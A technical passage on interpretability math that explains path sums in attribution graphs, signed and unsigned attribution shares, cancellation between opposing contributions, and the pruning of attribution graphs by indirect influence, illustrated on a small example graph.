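The inverse also gives the activations. Let h be the list of all node values on the prompt, and b the list of the values each node has before it receives anything through an edge. Then h = b + A·h, so h = (I − A)^−1 · b. In the small graph, b is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) because only the inputs have a value of their own. The solution is h = (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2), and its last entry is y. In a real attribution graph, b also contains the error nodes and any biases.

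This works because the graph contains only active features, and an active ReLU feature passes its preactivation on unchanged. In a general network the set of active units depends on the input, so the forward pass is not a linear system. *Parallel Complexity of Forward and Backward Propagation* (2017) writes both passes of a neural network as triangular systems, which it treats as approximate for the forward pass and exact for the backward pass.

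### The norm condition in SCAN

Some papers state the closed form with a condition that a graph without loops doesn't need. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses path sums to change facts stored in a language model. The method builds an attribution graph for the model's old answer, adds up the paths between all pairs of nodes, and for each node keeps only the incoming edges from the sources with the largest totals. It then adjusts the decoder vectors of the remaining features until the model gives the new answer. On the smallest model tested, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, 99.1% of the edits from one benchmark took effect, 82.6% also held for reworded prompts, and 92.4% of the checks on unrelated facts still passed. The harmonic mean of these scores was 91.0, compared with 66.0 for the next best method. The scores evaluate the whole editing procedure, so they are weak evidence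 about the path sum.

Their proposition gives the total as (I − A)^−1 − I if the norm of A, a measure of how much the matrix can stretch a vector, is below 1. The proof uses this condition only to show that A^k shrinks towards zero as k grows. In a graph without loops, A^k reaches zero whatever the norm of A, so the condition isn't needed.

The condition would also exclude most real graphs. A single entry of 1 or more makes the usual matrix norms at least 1, and Liu and colleagues' entries are gradients multiplied by activations, which can be large. The small graph above also fails the condition. A turns a unit of e1 into two units of f1, so its norm is at least 2, but the inverse is still exact.

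An appendix to the paper does point out that A is nilpotent once the nodes are in layer order, and the algorithm there avoids the inverse. It starts from A_1 = A and repeats

A_k = A·A_(k−1) + A

Each round adds one power, so A_2 = A + A² and A_3 = A + A² + A³. For a 26-layer model such as Gemma 2 2B, with features in every layer, the result stops changing after 27 rounds at the latest. With fewer rounds, the totals leave out the longest paths. (Liu and colleagues multiply edge attributions, so their products also include the activations of the features in the middle of a path. What this does to the meaning of the total belongs to the discussion of signs and normalization.)

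### When convergence does matter

Convergence becomes a real question once the graph has a loop. Suppose f points to g with weight a, and g points back to f with weight b. A path from f to g can go round the loop any number of times first, so the path sum is

a + a·(ab) + a·(ab)² + … = a / (1 − ab)

provided that ab lies between −1 and 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, the sum is 0.667. With a = 2 and b = 1, the series is 2 + 4 + 8 + … and has no finite value. The matrix I − A still has an inverse in that case, and the entry from f to g is 2 / (1 − 2) = −2. A program that inverts the matrix would return this number without any warning.

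The Neumann series converges exactly when every eigenvalue of A is smaller than 1 in absolute value. An eigenvalue is a factor by which the matrix scales some nonzero vector without otherwise changing its direction. A norm below 1 guarantees convergence but isn't required. For example, all the eigenvalues of a strictly triangular matrix are zero, so its series converges however large its norm is.

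The same sum has older uses, on graphs with and without loops. In the 1920s the geneticist Sewall Wright developed path analysis, which multiplies the coefficients along each path of a causal diagram and adds the products. These diagrams usually have no loops. Wassily Leontief's input-output tables, from the 1930s, do have loops, because industries buy from one another. Suppose a dollar's worth of steel takes 40 cents of coal, and a dollar's worth of coal takes 10 cents of steel. To deliver one dollar of steel to customers, the economy has to produce 1 / (1 − 0.04), or about 1.04, dollars of steel, since some of it goes into mining the coal. The series should include the trips around the loop because they are real purchases.

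Leo Katz's 1953 centrality measure ranks people in a group by who names whom, counting chains of people as well as direct choices. Two people who name each other form a loop, so the measure multiplies each step by a factor small enough for the series to converge. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) adapts Katz's formula to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It divides the matrix of direct attributions between tokens by its largest entry and weights each path according to its length. Attribution runs from earlier tokens to later ones, so the series would end even without the weighting, which sets how much long paths count.

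The same paper scores a token r by (1 + In) · Out, where In is the sum over all paths that reach r and Out is the sum over all paths from r to the tokens under study. Any path through r consists of a path into r followed by a path out of it, so In · Out is the sum over all paths that pass through r. The added 1 includes the paths that begin at r.

In attribution graphs, loops come from merging nodes. Researchers often group features with similar roles to make a graph readable, and a group can span several layers. If we merge f1 and f3 in the small graph into a group G, the edge f1→f3 becomes an edge from G to itself with weight 1. The matrix I − A then has a zero on its diagonal and no inverse.

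Deleting the edge from G to itself leaves a graph without loops but gives the wrong path sum from e2 to y. The merged edge from G to y has weight 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the sum is 1 × (−1) × 1.5 = −1.5 instead of −1. The merged graph includes a path that the network lacks, in which e2 affects f3 and then reaches y through f1's edge.

A norm below 1 ensures that the series converges, but the sum can still include paths that don't exist in the network. For example, merging a1 and a3 in the chain a1→b→a3, where both weights are 0.5, gives the loop from above. The path sum from the group to b is then 0.667, although the network's only path from a1 to b has weight 0.5.

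It is safer to compute path sums on the ungrouped graph, or to shrink the graph by elimination. Edelman and colleagues show how to remove a node without changing the path sums between the others. One adds to every pair of its neighbours the weight of the detour through it:

new w(s→t) = w(s→t) + w(s→v) · w(v→t)

Eliminating f3 from the small graph raises the weight of f1→y from 0.5 to 1.5 and creates an edge f2→y with weight −1. The total influences of e1 and e2 on y are still 3 and −1. Eliminating a node deletes its row and column from (I − A)^−1 and leaves the other entries unchanged.

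### The inverse as a product over layers

Like the product of layer matrices from the previous section, the inverse is a product with one factor per layer. Let A_l be the matrix that has the same rows as A for the nodes in layer l and zeros everywhere else. It holds the edges into layer l, and A = A_1 + A_2 + … + A_L.

The product A_l·A_m describes paths that first take an edge into layer m and then an edge into layer l. Such a path exists only if m comes before l. Hence A_l·A_m = 0 whenever l ≤ m, and in particular A_l·A_l = 0. Now multiply out

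(I − A_1)(I − A_2) … (I − A_L)

Every term with two or more factors has a lower layer to the left of a higher one, so it vanishes. What remains is I − A_1 − A_2 − … − A_L = I − A. Each bracket is easy to invert, because (I + A_l)(I − A_l) = I − A_l·A_l = I. Inverting a product reverses the order of its factors, so

(I − A)^−1 = (I + A_L) … (I + A_2)(I + A_1)

In the small graph, f1 and f2 form layer 1, f3 forms layer 2 and y forms layer 3. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) represents one unit at e1. Multiplying it by I + A_1 adds 2 at f1. Multiplying the result by I + A_2 adds 2 at f3, and then multiplying by I + A_3 adds 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 3 at y. The final vector, (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 3), is the column of (I − A)^−1 for e1.

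Like the transformer's residual connection, the identity matrix in each factor carries every node's value along unchanged, so an edge from layer 2 to layer 7 can still use the layer-2 value after the factors for layers 3 to 6 have been applied. Attention rollout uses factors of the same form, except that it halves them. Its rows and columns stand for token positions, which each layer reuses, whereas here every node in every layer has its own row and column.

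We can multiply the factors in any grouping as long as their order stays the same. Edelman and colleagues split the inverse further, into one factor per edge. For a graph with five nodes and four edges, they count 42 ways to place the brackets. One works forward from the sources, one works backward from the output, and three mix the two directions. The other 37 begin by multiplying two matrices.

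### Solving for one output

Someone who wants to explain one logit needs only the row of (I − A)^−1 that belongs to it. Call this row s. Multiplying it by I − A must give the corresponding row of the identity matrix, which has a 1 at y and zeros elsewhere:

s·(I − A) = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)

For any node v other than y, the equation for column v is

s(v) = the sum over all u of s(u) · w(v→u)

and s(y) = 1. This is the recursion S(v) from the first section. Since A is triangular, s(v) depends only on nodes later in the order. One can start with y and fill in the rest from right to left, which gives s = (3, −1, 1.5, −1, 1, 1). The technique is back substitution, the standard way of solving a triangular system. It yields the path sums from every node to one output without computing the other rows of the inverse.

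Solving for a column instead gives the effect of one source on every node, as in the calculation for e1 above. Edelman and colleagues expect the backward direction to take less computation when sources outnumber outputs, as they normally do in an attribution graph with thousands of features and a few logits. The section on computational cost compares the operation counts.

The method also applies to graphs whose nodes are tokens instead of features. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), the nodes are the prompt and answer tokens, and each generated token receives edges from all earlier tokens. A prompt token can thus influence the end of the answer through the reasoning in between. Explaining one answer token means solving for one row of a total-influence matrix, and explaining a longer passage means summing the rows of its tokens.

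Backpropagation solves the same kind of system with derivatives as the edge weights. Boughammoura (2026), in *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System*, stacks the gradients of all layers into one long vector X and writes the backward pass as

(I − 𝓑)·X = G

where G contains the gradient of the loss at the output layer and zeros elsewhere. The matrix 𝓑 consists of one block for each pair of adjacent layers, namely the transposed weight matrix times the derivatives of the activation functions. For a network with L layers, 𝓑^L = 0, so the Neumann series has at most L terms. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) arrives at a block-triangular system by treating each layer's computation as a constraint, and also solves it by back substitution.

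In a network without skip connections, information can get from one layer to another only through all the layers in between, so each block of the inverse is a single product of matrices. Boughammoura notes that this no longer holds with residual connections. It also doesn't hold for attribution graphs, since their edges can skip layers. A path from layer 1 to layer 5 can visit or skip each of layers 2, 3 and 4, so the corresponding block of the inverse is a sum of eight products, one for each possible sequence of layers.

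Edelman and colleagues implemented this equivalence directly. They built a matrix whose entries were linear maps and passed it to the standard triangular solver in the programming language Julia. The solver carried out backpropagation, although it was not written for neural networks.

In a graph of virtual weights, the path sum is therefore the derivative of the output with respect to a source's activation, with the attention patterns, normalization factors and set of active features held fixed as they were on the prompt.

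### Stopping after a few terms

The partial sums of the series are useful on their own, because they separate short paths from long ones. Starting from h = b and repeatedly replacing h with b + A·h gives (I + A)·b, then (I + A + A²)·b, and so on. For the small graph, the feature values and the output develop as follows:

| Step | f1 | f2 | f3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
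| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The differences between successive values of y show that one-edge paths from the inputs contribute 0, two-edge paths contribute 1 and three-edge paths contribute 1. Further steps do not change y.

Elhage and colleagues carried out this iteration when they measured chains of attention heads by running the model repeatedly. The heads are the nodes, and runs of the model replace multiplications by A. The run without any head outputs corresponds to step 0, and each further run is one more step. In a two-layer model, step 2 includes every path, so it must reproduce the model's ordinary output.

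They compared the runs by loss, which is not linear in the logits, so the effect they found for two-head chains is that of adding them when the shorter paths are already present. Other ways of removing the chains could give a different figure.

Truncation is safe if the later terms are small, but the absence of loops doesn't guarantee that. In the small graph, the successive terms from e1 to y are 0, 1 and 2, so the longest path contributes the most. In the graph with 102 features, only about 0.13% of the paths have ten edges or fewer. Whether the longer paths matter depends on their weights. Veit and colleagues, for instance, found that short paths supplied most of the gradient in their image networks. Even without loops, a norm q below 1 limits the error, because the terms after A^K have a total norm of at most q^(K+1) / (1 − q). For q = 0.5 and K = 10, this is about 0.001.

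Because the attention patterns are frozen, the series omits the effect that one head has by changing where another head attends, however many terms are summed. Elhage and colleagues found that two-head chains contributed little, but they stress that this result concerns only chains in which heads pass on information that earlier heads have moved. The model they studied relied on induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. These heads depend on a head in the first layer that marks each position with the token before it, and this mark affects where the induction head attends. This pair of heads could therefore play a large role despite the small contribution of two-head chains.

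## Signs and normalization: what a path weight measures

The inverse sums over paths using whatever edge weights the matrix contains. With virtual weights, the result is a derivative. Analysts usually want to know how much of the output a feature accounts for on a given prompt, on a scale that lets them compare thousands of features. To measure this, they have to include the activations and decide how to treat negative edges, a choice that can turn a negative score into a positive one.

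### Why edge attributions cannot be multiplied

Attribution graphs store edge attributions, so it is tempting to put these numbers straight into the matrix. On the small graph with two inputs, the three paths then get the wrong weights:

| Path | Contribution to y | Product of edge attributions |
|---|---|---|
| e1→f1→f3→y | 2 | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 |
| e1→f1→y | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| e2→f2→f3→y | −1 | 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1 |
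| Total | 2 | 5 |

The output y is 2, not 5. The edge e1→f1 gives f1 its activation of 2. The next edge's attribution is that activation times a virtual weight, so multiplying the two attributions counts the 2 twice. In general, the product of edge attributions along a path is the path's true contribution multiplied by the activations of all the intermediate nodes.

These extra factors depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we double f1's encoder vector and halve its decoder vector, the transcoder's output stays the same, but f1's activation and the attribution of e1→f1 both rise to 4. The attribution of f1→f3 stays at 2, so the product along the first path goes from 4 to 8. The virtual weights change to 4 and 0.5, and their product is still 2.

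SCAN, the fact-editing method from the previous section, ranks each node's sources by totals of this kind, so it favours paths through strongly active features.

### Signed shares

The extra factors disappear if we divide each edge attribution by the target's preactivation:

share(s→t) = A(s→t) / h(t)

An active ReLU feature passes its preactivation on unchanged, so h(f1) = a(f1). The activation in the numerator of one edge cancels the preactivation in the denominator of the edge before it. For a path from s through m to y,

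[a(s) · w(s→m) / a(m)] × [a(m) · w(m→y) / y] = a(s) · w(s→m) · w(m→y) / y

A path's weight is its contribution divided by the output. This also holds for longer paths, because each intermediate activation appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator and cancels.

In the small graph, f3 has a preactivation of 1 and receives 2 from f1 and −1 from f2, so the shares are +200% and −100%. The output receives 50% from f1 and 50% from f3, while f1 and f2 each get 100% of their input from one embedding. The path sums are

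- e1: 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.5
- e2: 1 × (−1) × 0.5 = −0.5

So e1 accounts for +150% of y and e2 for −50%. These are the contributions of +3 and −1 from the first section, divided by y = 2. If a feature has a bias, h(t) must include it, and the bias then has its own share.

Let D be the diagonal matrix of the activations. The matrix of signed shares is D^−1·A·D, and its Neumann series sums to D^−1·(I − A)^−1·D. The path sums of signed shares are therefore exactly the path sums of virtual weights in different units.

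Both paths from e1 use the edge e1→f1, but when the graph is linear, their contributions can be added without counting this edge twice. Abnar and Zuidema's maximum flow corrects for shared edges, but Oskin (2026) argues in *Through the Looking Glass* that signed contributions need no such correction. Flow capacities cannot be negative, and maximum flow measures how much could get through instead of how much arrives.

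Oskin estimated the number of nodes in a two-level graph by multiplying the number of components that feed the output directly by the number that typically feed each of them. Across 18 models, this overstated the graph's size by a median factor of 3.6, because many nodes share the same sources and the product counts those sources more than once. He suggested ranking components by their path sums as a next step but did not test it.

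### Unsigned influence as a random walk

The alternative is to make every edge attribution positive and divide by the sum of the absolute values:

unsigned share(s→t) = |A(s→t)| / the sum over all sources u of |A(u→t)|

The shares into each target then lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. At f3, the inputs 2 and −1 become 2/3 and 1/3. The other shares in the small graph don't change, since all the other inputs are positive. Path sums on these weights give the indirect influence:

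- e1: 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.83
- e2: 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.17

| Node | Contribution to y | Signed share | Unsigned influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | +3 | +150% | 83% |
| e2 | −1 | −50% | 17% |
| f1 | +3 | +150% | 83% |
| f2 | −1 | −50% | 17% |
| f3 | +1 | +50% | 50% |

Without e2, y would be 3 instead of 2. The unsigned calculation still gives e2 a sixth of the influence, on the same scale as the input that produces the output. (The features do not add up to 100% in either column, because one path passes through both f1 and f3.)

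The unsigned influence of a node on y is the probability that a random walk backward from y reaches that node, if each step chooses a source with probability equal to its unsigned share. Out of 6,000 walks, about 3,000 go from y to f1 and then to e1. The other 3,000 go to f3, where about 2,000 continue to f1 and e1, and 1,000 continue to f2 and e2. In total, about 5,000 walks end at e1 and 1,000 at e2.

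A path's weight is the probability that the walker takes that path. Since the graph has no loops, the walker visits each node at most once, so a node's influence is the probability that the walker visits it. The influences of all nodes except y add up to the average number of steps in a walk, which is 2.5 here. In a full attribution graph, walks end at token embeddings or error nodes. The pruning algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues, which the next section covers, uses this version because it produces nonnegative scores with a fixed total.

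Signed shares also correspond to a walk if the walker keeps track of a sign and a multiplier. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proves a result of this type for ReLU networks. It describes the backward pass as a two-player game in which the turn passes to the opponent at each negative weight and a multiplier tracks the size of the weights. The gradient is the difference between two nonnegative quantities, one for each player.

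The random walk gives signed shares if the walker's sign flips at every negative edge and its weight is multiplied at each node by the gross input (the sum of absolute values) divided by the net input (the sum with signs). This multiplier is 3 at f3, where the gross input is 3 and the net input is 1, and it is 1 at every other node. The walks to e2 have probability 1/6, a multiplier of 3 and a negative sign, which gives −0.5. The walks to e1 give 1/2 + 1/3 × 3 = 1.5. These match the earlier signed shares. Unsigned influence omits the sign and the multiplier, so the two measures agree whenever no node receives inputs of opposite signs.

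### When inputs nearly cancel

If a node receives inputs of +10 and −9, its net input is 1, so the signed shares are +1000% and −900%. The argument against signed shares is that they can produce values like these, which several methods avoid by changing the denominator.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods that distribute a network's output backward, layer by layer, as credit. Its αβ rule divides positive inputs by the positive total and negative inputs by the negative total, then multiplies the two groups by α and −β, with α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive inputs receive credit. *Playing the Network Backward* notes that this case is identical to the older method Excitation Backprop, a random walk that never crosses a negative edge.

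In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) keep the signs but limit how small the denominator can get. The denominator has the sign of the net input, and its magnitude is the larger of the net input's magnitude and 0.8 times the gross input. The absolute shares into a node therefore sum to at most 1/0.8 = 1.25.

| Rule | Denominator | Share of +10 | Share of −9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
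| Signed | 1 | +1000% | −900% | 100% |
| Unsigned | 19 | 53% | 47% | 100% |
| Positive inputs only | 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| αβ rule with α = 2, β = 1 | 10 and 9 | +200% | −100% | 100% |
| Floor at 0.8 of gross | 15.2 | +66% | −59% | 7% |

The floor prevents huge shares, but the shares no longer sum to 100%. In the small graph, e1 gets 92% and e2 gets −21%, which leaves 29% of the output unassigned.

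A share of 1000% at one node does not necessarily lead to a large path sum, because the node's share of the output may be small. Suppose e2 has an activation of 1.9 instead of 1. Then f3 receives 2 − 1.9 = 0.1, and its incoming shares are +2000% and −1900%. But f3 now adds only 0.1 to an output of 1.1, so its share of y is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Multiplying −1900% by 0.1/1.1 gives e2 a share of −173%, which is its contribution of −1.9 divided by 1.1.

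In the same example, the unsigned influence of e2 falls from 17% to 4%. Feature f3 adds little to the output, so the walker rarely visits it and therefore rarely reaches e2. The more completely an input suppresses a feature, the less influence it has through that feature. When the suppression is total, f3 is inactive and drops out of the graph.

Signed shares become useless when the output is close to zero, for example when the target is the difference between two nearly equal logits. In that case one can report the contributions in logits, without dividing by the output.

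Signed weights also fail when a node's effect is not proportional to its net input, because terms on neighbouring edges then no longer cancel. This happens in Chen and colleagues' graph, which includes paths through the scores from which an attention head computes its pattern. A score near zero can still produce a large attention weight. The graph also leaves out bias terms. A node can therefore receive a lot of credit while the sum used to divide that credit among its sources is almost zero.

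### How much cancels in trained networks

Oskin measured cancellation at the output. He trained a model with the GPT-2 small architecture and split the predicted token's logit into contributions from 46,080 components, each an MLP neuron or a single output channel of an attention head. At the median, the contributions against the token add up to 20 times the net contribution. Across 18 models, 12 of them trained by other groups, the median was seven times. At that ratio, the supporting contributions add up to eight times the net, so a random walker starting at the logit would step first to an opposing component with probability 7/15.

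These are raw components, not transcoder features. Features are sparse, so they may cancel less, but Oskin did not measure them.

He then counted how many components it takes to reach 90% of the total, using 115 predictions that the model made with a probability of at least 0.3. Three denominators gave very different medians:

| Denominator | Components needed |
|---|---|
| Net contribution | 53 |
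| Positive contributions only | 11,974 |
| Absolute contributions | 23,971 |

Oskin's conclusion that a prediction rests on a few dozen components, and that the larger counts come from including the opposing mass, is too strong. The net count is small partly because cancellation shrinks the total that the components have to reach. If 21 components contribute +1 each and 20 contribute −1 each, the net is 1, so any one of the 21 reaches 90% of it, although nothing sets that one apart from the other 20 positive components. In Oskin's model, the top 53 components have only about 4% of the supporting mass, going by the median ratio.

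Removing components and rerunning the model gives stronger evidence. Removing the 128 largest contributors changed nearly every prediction, while removing random components changed at most 5%. Oskin also divided the drop in the predicted token's logit by the average change in all the other logits. With 64 components removed, this ratio was 5.5 when components were ranked by signed contribution and 3.2 when they were ranked by absolute value. Ranking by absolute value also selects components whose removal can raise the token's logit.

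This supports keeping the sign when ranking components, but it doesn't settle the choice between the net and the positive denominator, because both use the same ranking. The logit fell by only 42–50% of the sum of the removed contributions, because the remaining components compensated for part of the loss.

Cancellation seems to be worse inside the network than at the output. Oskin reports that about a dozen upstream components account for 90% of a neuron's input when he divides by the net input, but many thousands are needed when he uses absolute values. The multipliers from the random walk compound along a path. If every node had a gross-to-net ratio of 15, a path through five nodes would have a multiplier of about 760,000, and the exact total would be a small difference between very large sums.

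*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) measures cancellation between whole paths. The method moves in small steps from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input. At each step it multiplies the derivatives along a path, and the path's contribution is the accumulated effect on the output. The contributions of all paths add up to the difference between the outputs for the two inputs. Liu and colleagues point out that a path's contribution, defined this way, is equivalent to the influence paths that Lu and colleagues introduced in 2020 to study subject–verb agreement in LSTMs, an older type of language model. The newer paper adds a measurement of cancellation at several levels of detail.

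With a baseline of zero, every feature in the small graph stays active along the way, so the three paths keep their contributions of 2, 1 and −1. The edges into y don't cancel, because f1 and f3 each add 1, but the paths have a gross contribution of 4 and a net of 2. Splitting a contribution into parts can raise but not lower the gross total, and it leaves the net unchanged.

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues measured this increase in networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained to recognize handwritten digits. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, they compared its 128 outgoing edges with the 16,384 paths that run from it to an output. Across 12,400 combinations of neuron, digit and output, the ratio of gross to net contribution was about three times as large for paths as for edges. The distribution of this ratio was nearly the same in three networks with different random starting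 weights.

### Tests of the competing rules

Chen and colleagues tested their floor by setting input tokens to zero, first from most to least important by their method's ranking and then in reverse. If the ranking is good, the probability of the predicted token falls faster in the first order. They tried eight floors, from 0 to 2 times the gross input, on 15 short prompts. Without a floor, the ranking was right on 53% of the prompts, which is chance level. With any floor of 0.2 or more, it was right on all of them, and the size of the effect showed no trend as the floor increased.

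The test supports using a floor in a graph like theirs, but 15 prompts are too few to choose among the values. Floors of 1 and above performed as well as 0.8 even though they replace the net denominator completely, so the ranking of tokens evidently doesn't depend on exact shares. At a floor of 2, the absolute shares into each node add up to only one half, so each additional step halves the total absolute weight of the paths.

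A larger comparison, on 300 sentences with GPT-2 small, also suggests that dropping the signs does little harm when the goal is to find the tokens that matter. The test score is the area between the two probability curves. Chen and colleagues' method scored 0.085, and Information Flow Routes, which uses only nonnegative scores and the same proximity formula as ALTI, scored 0.084. Two signed LRP methods scored 0.066 and 0.049, and a random ranking scored −0.001.

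The signs matter more for explaining what a token does. Chen and colleagues used prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Alice". Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found attention heads that detect the second "Bob" and suppress that name. In comparison prompts where no name repeats, a name in the same position received 23.9% of the positive credit for predicting itself and 8.7% for predicting an unrelated name. The second "Bob" received only 7.3% for predicting "Bob". Its credit was negative in three of five other models, all from one family.

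Information Flow Routes gave 7.2% in both comparison cases, so it detected no copying. This is partly because its scores do not depend on the choice of output token. Unsigned influence in an attribution graph would avoid that problem because it starts from a particular logit, but it could not give the suppressing token a negative score.

In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz drop negative values for a different reason. Their method, CAGE, uses an ordinary attribution method to score edges between tokens or whole sentences. They argue that negative values make the totals unstable as they pass through the graph, with signs flipping and influences cancelling. CAGE therefore keeps only the positive scores and divides them by their sum. On the small graph, this rule would give e1 100% and e2 nothing.

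Three versions were compared on 100 multi-step reasoning questions. The test deletes prompt sentences in order of importance and measures the area under the curve of the answer's probability, so a smaller area is better.

| Model and source of the edges | Positive, normalized | Positive, not normalized | Raw, with signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, deleting sentences | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
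| Qwen 3 8B, attention × gradients | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.354 |
| Qwen 3 14B, deleting sentences | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.180 |

Walker and Ewetz write that relaxing either condition consistently made the results worse. The results were clearly worse with edges from deleted sentences. With edges from attention and gradients, the version without normalization did slightly better on the smaller model, but the gap of 0.005 means little given standard deviations of about 0.15.

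The comparison does not test exact signed shares. In the raw version, an edge is, for example, the drop in a sentence's log-probability when an earlier sentence is deleted. Multiplying two such drops does not give another drop in log-probability, for the same reason that edge attributions cannot be multiplied, so the raw version would have been wrong even if all its values had been positive. Walker and Ewetz changed only the signs in one case, from the second column to the third, and the scores moved by 0.008 or less.

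### Whether the cancelled part does anything

If opposing contributions are a by-product of how the network stores information, an explanation can leave them out, and giving them positive influence is a mistake. If they are part of the computation, an explanation that leaves them out is incomplete.

Oskin takes the first view. He attributes the opposing mass to layers that move and reorganize the contents of the residual stream, regardless of what the model is about to predict. To test for real opposition, he collected 100 pairs of positions per model that end in the same four tokens but lead to different confident predictions, and looked for components that suppress the losing token. Removing eight of the components that most strongly supported the winner changed the prediction in 30–72% of pairs, depending on the model. Removing eight components that pushed against the loser made the loser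 win in 8–26% of pairs, and would have done the same for any other token. The loser's net contribution was still positive in at least 95% of pairs, so it lost because the winner's was larger.

The test covers components that act directly on the logit. In the Alice and Bob example, the suppressing heads work by changing where later heads attend. Path weights computed with frozen attention patterns leave out this effect, whether or not the weights are signed.

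The results from the digit networks suggest the opposite. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues examined a neuron that is active on images of the digit 3 but adds almost nothing to the score for "3", because its strong positive and negative paths to that output nearly cancel. They switched all of its positive paths to their values from the baseline image and measured the change in the output, and separately did the same with all the negative paths. Each change closely matched the total predicted from the path contributions. So in this network the cancelled contributions are real effects, and removing only the positive or only the negative ones would change the output.

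A sum over paths gives only their net influence, so finding paths that cancel requires searching for individually strong ones. For a single input with fixed edge weights, the logarithm of a path's absolute weight is a sum over its edges. The k strongest paths are then the k longest paths in a graph without loops, which known algorithms can find in polynomial time. Finding them is harder when there are many steps between baseline and input, because each step has its own edge weights. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues use a search that discards groups of paths when the upper bound on their strength is too low. On a laptop, it found the 100,000 strongest of about 10^28 paths through a 12-layer network in 11 minutes, but it needed 80 GB of memory, more than twice what the machine had.

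## Pruning attribution graphs by indirect influence

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic make attribution graphs small enough to read by pruning first nodes and then edges. Both stages use the unsigned indirect influence from the previous section, which is the probability that a random walk backward from the output visits a given node.

### The algorithm

From here on, A is the matrix of unsigned shares, with one row per target and one column per source. The algorithm has seven steps:

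1. Take the absolute value of every edge attribution.
2. Divide each row by its sum, so that the inputs of every target add up to 1. The rows of token embeddings and error nodes stay at zero, because nothing in the graph feeds them.
3. Compute B = (I − A)^−1 − I, which holds the path sums between all pairs of nodes.
4. Average the rows of B that belong to the logits, using the model's probability for each token as the weight. This gives each node one number, its influence on the logits.
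5. Sort the nodes by influence and keep those at the top, up to about 80% of the total.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 4 on the remaining nodes.
7. Score each edge by multiplying its weight in A by the influence of its target. Keep the highest-scoring edges that together hold about 98% of the total score.

In the small graph with two inputs, three features and one output, the edge f1→f3 has a weight of 2/3 and f3 has an influence of 0.5, so the edge scores 0.33, which is the probability that a random walk crosses it. The other edge out of f1 goes straight to y and scores 0.5. The two scores add up to f1's influence, 0.83. A node's influence always equals the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges, so the two stages rank nodes and edges on the same scale.

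Logits have no outgoing edges, so their influence in B is zero and every edge into a logit would score zero in step 7. The published pseudocode therefore sets each logit's influence to its probability before it scores the edges. It makes no such correction in step 5, where the logits would rank last and disappear from the graph, so a working program has to exempt them.

The choice of logits can change which features pruning keeps. Suppose y has a probability of 0.6, and we add a second logit z with a probability of 0.2 whose only input is f2. The influence of f2 is then 0.6 × 0.17 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.3, about the same as f3's, while f1 has 0.5. With y alone, f2 had far less influence than the other two. The library of Hanna and colleagues includes the most likely tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens.

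The 80% and 98% thresholds reduce the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold, though both figures depend on the length of the prompt. Most of the reduction in edges comes from removing nodes. If edges were spread evenly over pairs of nodes, keeping a tenth of the nodes would leave a hundredth of the edges, and step 7 would then remove four fifths of those. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to interpret.

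### Which side to multiply from

The pseudocode stores the edge from node i to node j at A[j, i], and this report's matrices use the same layout. The entry of B in row t and column s is therefore the influence of s on t, and the influences on a logit are in that logit's row. To pick out that row, we must multiply B on the left by the logit weights.

The pseudocode multiplies from the right. On the small graph, the vector of logit weights is p = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), in the order e1, e2, f1, f2, f3, y. The two products are

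p·B = (0.83, 0.17, 0.83, 0.17, 0.50, 0)

B·p = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The first product is the list of influences on y. The second is the column for y, which holds y's influence on the other nodes and is all zeros because y is at the end of the graph. A program that follows the pseudocode literally would give every node an influence of zero and then divide zero by zero when it computes the cumulative shares. The main text of the paper correctly describes the calculation as a weighted average of rows.

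The safer repair is to keep the layout and change the order of the product. The edge-scoring line in the pseudocode needs no change, since it already multiplies each row by the influence of that row's target. Storing the edges the other way round, at A[i, j], would give a wrong answer without any error message. Rows would then belong to sources, and dividing each row by its sum would make every node's outgoing edges add up to 1, which describes a random walk forward from the inputs. All forward walks in the small graph end at y, so every node other than y would get an influence of exactly 1 and the ranking would be meaningless.

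### Pruning the small graph

The three features have influences of 0.83 (f1), 0.50 (f3) and 0.17 (f2), which add up to 1.5. Going down the ranking, the cumulative shares are 56%, 89% and 100%. (The pseudocode ranks the tokens together with the features, but that leads to the same decisions about the features here.)

The pseudocode keeps a node if the cumulative share up to and including that node is at most 80%, so it keeps only f1. For edges, it also includes the edge that takes the total past 98%. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes this second rule for both nodes and edges. It keeps the fewest top nodes whose combined share reaches 80%, which here are f1 and f3. The two rules differ by one node, which hardly matters in a graph with hundreds of nodes. The second is still the better choice, because the first would keep nothing if one node held more than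 80% of the influence.

Both rules remove f2, but f2 has a large effect on the output:

| Feature removed | Influence | New value of y | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.83 | 0 | −2 |
| f3 | 0.50 | 1 | −1 |
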